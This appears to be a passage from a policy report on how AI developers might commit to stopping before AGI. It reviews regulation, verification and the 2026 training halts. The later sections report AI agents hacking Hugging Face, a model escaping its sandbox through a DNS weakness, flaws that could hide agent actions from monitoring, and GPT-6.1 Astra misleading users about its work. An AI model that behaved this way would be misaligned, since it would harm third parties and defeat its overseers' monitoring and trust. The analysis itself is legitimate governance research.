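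Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators lets outsiders see more of what happens inside a company. He compares them to the supervisors regulators place inside large banks, and calls this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams, as UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal is justified.

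Six people can't read everything a frontier company produces. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison with banks is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience with them. He still welcomed the move as a pilot. thezvi says the companies have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect.

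The new embedded arrangement has not yet had a hard test. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research came from an older, separate project, and Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Under the new arrangement, METR should be able to publish more of a finding like that, unless Anthropic treats the causes of the acceleration as architectural details.

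METR doesn't accept payment from the companies it evaluates, though it does accept access to their models and free use of them. A company could end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become inconvenient. The promise should therefore guarantee access for a fixed period and require the company to announce immediately if it ends that access early.

### A regulator that can block training

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for officials to have the power to stop or discourage the release of any model that could well cause a catastrophe, a power Amodei wants written into law. The company also proposed tying fines to global revenue and raising them for repeat violations, according to Quartz (2026).

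His November outline, which Diario TI describes in full, went further because it covered training and internal use as well as release. The law would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training it or using it internally, and to report serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Regulators could then block any training run, internal use or release that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would also make embedded evaluators compulsory.

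A qualified agency would also set capability thresholds and block a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute, but he doesn't give any figures. He specifies who would decide and how breaches would be detected, but leaves for later the level of capability that would trigger a block. thezvi complains that companies could comply with much of this on paper. Laboratories already test their models, for instance, and a company could write a risk report that looked thorough but revealed little.

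An agency also needs enough staff to use its powers. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized another proposed framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, must evaluate each frontier model before release but can't block it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the company can release the model anyway. A stop rule should instead treat a missed deadline as a refusal. Companies would then have a strong interest in a well-staffed agency, although a very slow one could delay harmless models for months.

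According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI said that Anthropic's lobbying aims at minimal oversight, whatever its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes. A draft bill from Anthropic, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

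A strict law could also face a veto from Trump, who opposes binding rules. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes it needs to pass. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join every Democrat. Wiblin expects narrower measures to have a better chance. One would stop companies from training more powerful models until they had protected their existing ones against theft by China. That would be a legally binding commitment to stop with a fairly clear trigger, though a company with excellent security could still go on to build AGI.

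| Device | Who decides | Who can see a breach | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter or trust | Directors or trustees | Insiders | Directors may lose their seats |
| Deposit with a trustee | Arbitrators | Whoever the contract lets in | The deposit |
| SB 53 and RAISE | State officials and courts | The state, helped by whistleblowers | Up to $1 million or $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The Commission, on request | Up to 3% of turnover |
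| Liability | Courts, after the harm | The victims | Damages, up to what the company owns |
| White House Accord | Each company | Its chosen evaluator | Embarrassment |
| Amodei's proposed law | An agency | Embedded evaluators | A blocked model and, under the June plan, fines |

### Promises that depend on rivals

In the toy case, a developer whose rival will never stop has no selfish reason to stop either. A developer could instead promise to stop if its rivals do. Pachocki's industry-wide limits would depend on a shared commitment by developers, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026). OpenAI says it now makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

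A conditional promise is easy to make, but if every company waits for the others, nobody stops. The drafter has to name the rivals, say who checks them, and set a date for the halt to begin once enough have signed. How many count as "enough" can determine whether an agreement ever takes effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and some still haven't. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it covered, and it took effect within 16 months. An AI agreement could similarly take effect once companies with most of the world's frontier computing power had joined.

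Competitors who agree to limit what they produce may also break antitrust law. In 1969 the US government sued the big carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution-control equipment, and they settled by promising not to do so. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its members had to avoid competitive bidding to keep the public safe. An agreement to delay better AI could resemble both cases. A court might accept that a shared safety standard applied by an outside body differs from a cartel, but a company's lawyers would be reluctant to rely on that.

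Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. This is a bigger problem for OpenAI's plan, which relies on standards that companies agree among themselves and, as Diario TI notes, gives government no specific role. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law, or it could impose the limit itself, in which case the companies wouldn't need to agree.

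### China and verified limits

Trump has argued for lighter rules because China could otherwise catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). In reply, Amodei proposes slowing China down too. He would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment, cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres over the internet, and protect American models and research secrets from theft. He would also act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a better one. thezvi thinks that America's lead is larger than Amodei acknowledges, so it can be more cautious.

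Wiblin's point about theft weakens the objection further. If China can steal the newest American models, which he thinks is entirely possible, then racing ahead gives China better models too. Halting to improve security would protect the American lead. This doesn't help if China can build equally good models from its own research and chips. In that case, only an agreement that includes China would stop both countries before artificial general intelligence.

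Such an agreement needs verification, and for that a limit on compute is much easier to use than a limit on capability. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. A run of 10^24 operations, the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, therefore takes about

10^24 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^9 seconds

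of work by one chip, or 29,000 days. A thousand chips could finish in a month, while 16 would need about five years. This is why the draft treaty can leave clusters of up to 16 such chips alone and place larger ones under monitoring. Inspectors could look for large sites by their electricity use, trace chips from the few factories that make the most advanced ones, and check on site what the machines are doing.

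A hidden cluster of a thousand chips would be much harder to find than a giant data centre. Better algorithms also let developers achieve more under any fixed cap, so the parties would have to keep lowering it, and each reduction would bring more and smaller sites under inspection.

The United States and China have so far agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but not on inspections. Wiblin thinks that stronger export controls would improve America's bargaining position if it ever wants a treaty. The controls could work as trade restrictions did in the Montreal Protocol, provided that the United States offers to lift them for countries that accept inspections. If they stay in place whatever China does, they only slow China down and give it another reason to make its own chips.

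## What developers have done when their own limits came near

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or delayed some of their work more than once, so people can now compare the companies' promises with their actions.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the frameworks of twelve companies with risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria covering how it identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and assigns responsibility for them, and they explained each score. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

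One of Stelling and colleagues' criteria was whether a company had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. No company scored above 50%. Most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as a pause, and didn't make clear who had the final say. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, so an outsider could rarely tell when a pause was due.

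The low marks partly reflect a demanding standard, since the nuclear industry has had decades to develop its rules. But a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could already have written much better policies. The study also covers only written policies, and a company with a vague policy could still behave well.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July. It pairs each dangerous capability with safeguards that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix contains commitments that apply when Anthropic is confident its rivals are doing the same. Since April the policy has also included a statement that leaves Anthropic free to pause whenever it thinks fit, without requiring it to.

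The other three companies have used stronger wording. OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and that one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The framework itself requires OpenAI to "halt further development" at the Critical level until it has specified good enough safeguards. Google DeepMind's response to a dangerous model "may involve" putting development "on hold". Meta's policy was to "stop development" of a model that reached its critical level. The Google and Meta wording comes from early 2025 versions of their policies, and later versions may differ.

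| Company | Trigger | Test | Decider | Action | Escape clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | A listed capability, such as fully automated AI research | Risk reports, with no fixed set of evaluations | Anthropic, with outside review of some reports | Strong argument that the risk is low | Industry safeguards bind Anthropic only if rivals adopt them |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own evaluations | OpenAI's leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its rules if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards |
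| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A "critical capability level" | Early-warning evaluations | Internal councils | Possible hold on deployment or development | The word "may" |
| Meta, 2025 | A model that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack | Threat modelling and expert tests | Meta's leaders | Stop development and restrict access | No trigger if Meta can reduce the risk, or if other tools would serve the attacker as well |

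Meta's clause is the bluntest, but the word "uniquely" weakens it a lot. If a rival had already released a model just as useful to a terrorist, Meta's model wouldn't meet the condition. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards fall across the industry.

None of the four names AGI. The closest triggers are those for AI research. Anthropic's applies when its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or when the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement also roughly corresponds to fully automated research. A company would almost certainly cross such a line before or while building AGI, so these clauses could largely substitute for a promise to stop before it. OpenAI's clause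 would require a halt, but only until the company had specified its safeguards.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Stelling and colleagues published their study in December 2025. By the end of February 2026, Anthropic had replaced the framework that scored highest.

Anthropic had already softened its original 2023 promise before it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The softened version said that if a model needed stricter safeguards that weren't ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", so it could use stopgap measures instead of pausing immediately.

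Anthropic rewrote its safety policy while it was finding it harder to show that its models were below one of the policy's thresholds. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out confidently was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Had the model crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing the main risks of models pursuing goals of their own and how it had dealt with them. The company published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, so it did much of the required work without declaring that it had reached the threshold. Two weeks after the determination, it published version 3.0 of the policy without the pledge to pause.

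Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does, and that if one paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. A company that fell behind would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

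*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. The public might then get a misleading picture of the danger.

Holden Karnofsky, who had defended conditional commitments in 2024, led work on the new version of Anthropic's policy. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he took significant responsibility for moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. But he conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was promising to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that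 impression.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong's copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that if the commitment had always depended on other companies, Anthropic could have written that directly. The commenter therefore called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "of course massive". This criticism is fair. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and warning that a promise may change is different from including a condition in the promise. Someone who joined or funded Anthropic because of its pledge to pause would have had good reason to feel misled.

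The argument about honesty is better, but it doesn't require dropping the pause. A city could get drivers to admit how fast they drive by abolishing speeding fines, but it would do less to slow them down. A company that doesn't trust itself to declare a threshold could let someone else do it. Anthropic has moved a little in that direction. Since April, its Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to authorise outside reviews of risk reports and has had to approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses.

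Anthropic has also kept revising its triggers. It issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July. Version 3.4 dropped the 2018 to 2024 baseline for the pace of progress. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. This guards against a slow baseline but also makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic made the change in the year its models came close to the threshold.

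### Astra reaches OpenAI's highest level

OpenAI's framework had a clearer test in early August 2026, when the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking, and paused some internal work on the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

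OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. It limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

The framework allowed OpenAI to continue developing a model at the "Critical" level, and to release it, once it had safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI also acted on preliminary evidence, more than three weeks before it was sure, which is how a safety margin should work.

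However, OpenAI itself judged that its safeguards were sufficient, and it was rewriting the rules at the time. In August it announced a new version of the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that in some cases dated back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The new version was meant to be stricter, with more monitoring and earlier safeguards. A company should update its rules as it learns how dangerous its models are, but it would be better to finish before a model reaches the highest level in those rules.

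### The pauses of August and September

In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited this incident and the early evidence about Astra as signs that the risks were growing. The company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to deploy. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, four days before it confirmed Astra's Critical rating.

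Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes". A halt should end this way, when a standard is met rather than on a set date. But OpenAI wrote the requirements after the incident and then judged whether it had met them.

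OpenAI's new monitoring may set back its research more in the long run than the pause. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the monitoring adds about 20% to the company's use of computing power. If that applied to all of its research computing, a fixed computing budget would support only 1/1.2, or 83%, as much research as before. OpenAI would lose the equivalent of about two months of research every year.

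Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks that summer, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The company did so after two incidents that it had disclosed in late July, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The pause was partial and mainly affected Anthropic's riskier reinforcement learning, and the company still finished training two new frontier models between August and October.

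On 14 September Altman described a change that could have made such halts less necessary. He said in The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that the older frameworks had focused on deploying finished models. He said OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable, before any reinforcement-learning run that it expected to make a model significantly more capable.

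Six days later, a model that OpenAI was training got onto the internet, which it was not allowed to do. Its task was to identify a person mentioned in a blog post. It found a weakness in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used it to question an outside chatbot, but it never identified the person. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should have followed but didn't, and staff took about two and a half more hours to stop the run.

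The escape was minor, but it showed that OpenAI could notice a problem quickly and still be slow to stop it. The company paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. During the pause, it gave teams of AI agents hints and some of its code, and told them to try to break out of their restricted environments. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

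OpenAI did not need anyone outside the company to agree that it was ready to resume frontier training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several more vulnerabilities during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. When they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, they said they had not verified the fixes.

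Meanwhile, OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Google announced its new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, the day before OpenAI resumed, with access restricted at first. Neither company was obliged to wait, and both had presumably planned their launches long before, but OpenAI could not have counted on anyone else stopping.

On 18 November OpenAI published new rules for research, internal deployment and external release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that models now train without an internet connection, that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, and that staff can shut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. This is a big improvement on two and a half hours, but only if the automatic shutdown works this time or someone gives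 the order promptly.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't meet the company's safety standards, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra, handled complex jobs on its own and was less likely to give up early.

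Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports the reasons given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also sometimes carried on with a task without checking with the user, even when that meant using outside tools in risky ways. Jain described a trade-off between making a model respect its limits and keeping it from giving up when a task gets hard, both of which OpenAI wants. OpenAI said the cancellation was separate from the September pause.

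This is probably the best example of restraint in 2026. Staff found the problem in their own tests, before any customer had been harmed, and the company gave up a product that was better in several ways. But OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so it lost an upgrade, not its only flagship.

However, OpenAI kept the underlying model. It hoped to build future GPT-6 models on the same pre-trained network, and was investigating what had caused the bad behaviour. Reusing the network makes sense if the fault lay in post-training. But cancelling a release does little to fulfil a promise to stop before AGI, because the company keeps the most expensive part of the system and can try again.

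### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's decision to delay pre-training of its next model from November to January is different because, according to Amodei, no incident or credible concern about one prompted it. Anthropic had raised the safety and security standards it required before training its next generation of models, and it needed time to meet them.

Mathur reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects, and then began moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and started replacing outside software with its own. It also began checking major new algorithms before using them in training, to see whether they would make models harder to monitor. Anthropic will extend the delay if Amodei isn't satisfied by January, according to The Straits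 Times.

Investors don't seem to have minded. Anthropic's shares, listed earlier in November, were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially for a newly listed company, but it counts against the idea that a listed company can't afford to announce a delay.

At one doubling every 122 days, models' time horizons grow by about 27% in six weeks. Anthropic's delay probably set it back by less than that, because the delay applied to pre-training and the company could still improve existing models through post-training, although it had moved some of its reinforcement-learning staff to other work. OpenAI had resumed training almost two months earlier. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders echoed Amodei's concerns on the same day, but their statement didn't include a matching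 delay.

| Halt | What set it off | Length | Cost | Who decides when it ends | Rivals meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Hugging Face break-in and early evidence about Astra | Two weeks, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | About 20% more computing for monitoring | OpenAI | Meta and xAI released models that month |
| Anthropic, August | Two incidents disclosed in July | Several weeks | No published figure | Anthropic | OpenAI had paused some training too |
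| OpenAI, September | A model reached the internet | 11 days | A "real" competitive cost, by OpenAI's account | OpenAI | Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Misleading and overstepping behaviour in tests | Release cancelled | An October launch | OpenAI | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Anthropic, November | Safeguards below its new standard | At least six weeks | Over 100 more staff moved to safety work | Anthropic | OpenAI had resumed training |

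Companies held back models in other ways too. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in April and later paused the general release of new frontier models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

### Did general AI have anything to do with it?

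Three of the five halts came after models did things their developers had not authorised. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it failed alignment tests, and Anthropic delayed its next model because of general worries about safeguards and security. A measured capability clearly played a part only in August, when OpenAI had evidence that Astra's hacking ability might be at the Critical level.

None of these companies said it was stopping because it was getting close to AGI. They might have had that in mind without saying so, but then one would expect halts after big advances in general ability. Some people called Astra AGI when it came out, and three days after the release began, OpenAI announced its automated research intern, which is much closer to what its framework treats as dangerous. OpenAI presented the intern as an achievement and kept training until a model got onto the internet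 two weeks later.

Anthropic's delay in pre-training is the best candidate for an exception. Its models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, and Anthropic had its own figures before METR published the finding. Amodei's essay also shows he was worried about recursive self-improvement, which is why Anthropic adopted its 14-day waiting period. He attributed the delay to safeguards, but faster progress is a good reason to want better ones.

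Incidents understandably lead to halts more often than measurements do. An incident has a date, usually a victim, and a cause that engineers can fix. Progress towards AGI has none of these, and a company can reasonably say on any given day that its model is only slightly better than it was the day before. A drafter could therefore write incidents into the promise, for example by requiring a halt whenever a model gets onto the internet without permission, until an outside evaluator has checked the repair. Such a clause would have made OpenAI's September decision an obligation and delayed its return to training.

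But a trigger based on incidents works only if the model misbehaves and somebody notices. A model could become generally more capable than people while following every instruction, and then no incident like those of 2026 would prompt its developer to stop.

### Two readings of the record

Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and the events of 2026 partly support him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, likewise said that his company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. OpenAI also said that the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). No written promise clearly required either company to go as far as it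 did. People who predicted that competition would make any voluntary halt impossible were wrong.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still be unimpressed. Apart from the cancelled release, the halts lasted days or weeks, and each covered only part of the company's work. They also served the companies' own interests, because a developer whose agents break into other businesses faces lawsuits, investigations and angry customers. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any sensible company would stop to fix that, even if it cared only about profit. thezvi thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

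The sceptic's reading fits the pauses that followed incidents better than it fits the cancelled release or Anthropic's delay, because in those last two cases the companies acted before anyone outside the companies had been harmed. Those two decisions are evidence that safety staff can win an argument over a launch date or a training schedule.

These cases are weaker evidence about whether a company would keep a promise to stop before AGI. In each case, the company expected to continue once its engineers had fixed a problem, and it decided for itself when the fix was good enough. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet had to choose between stopping for years and continuing despite a danger its engineers didn't know how to fix.
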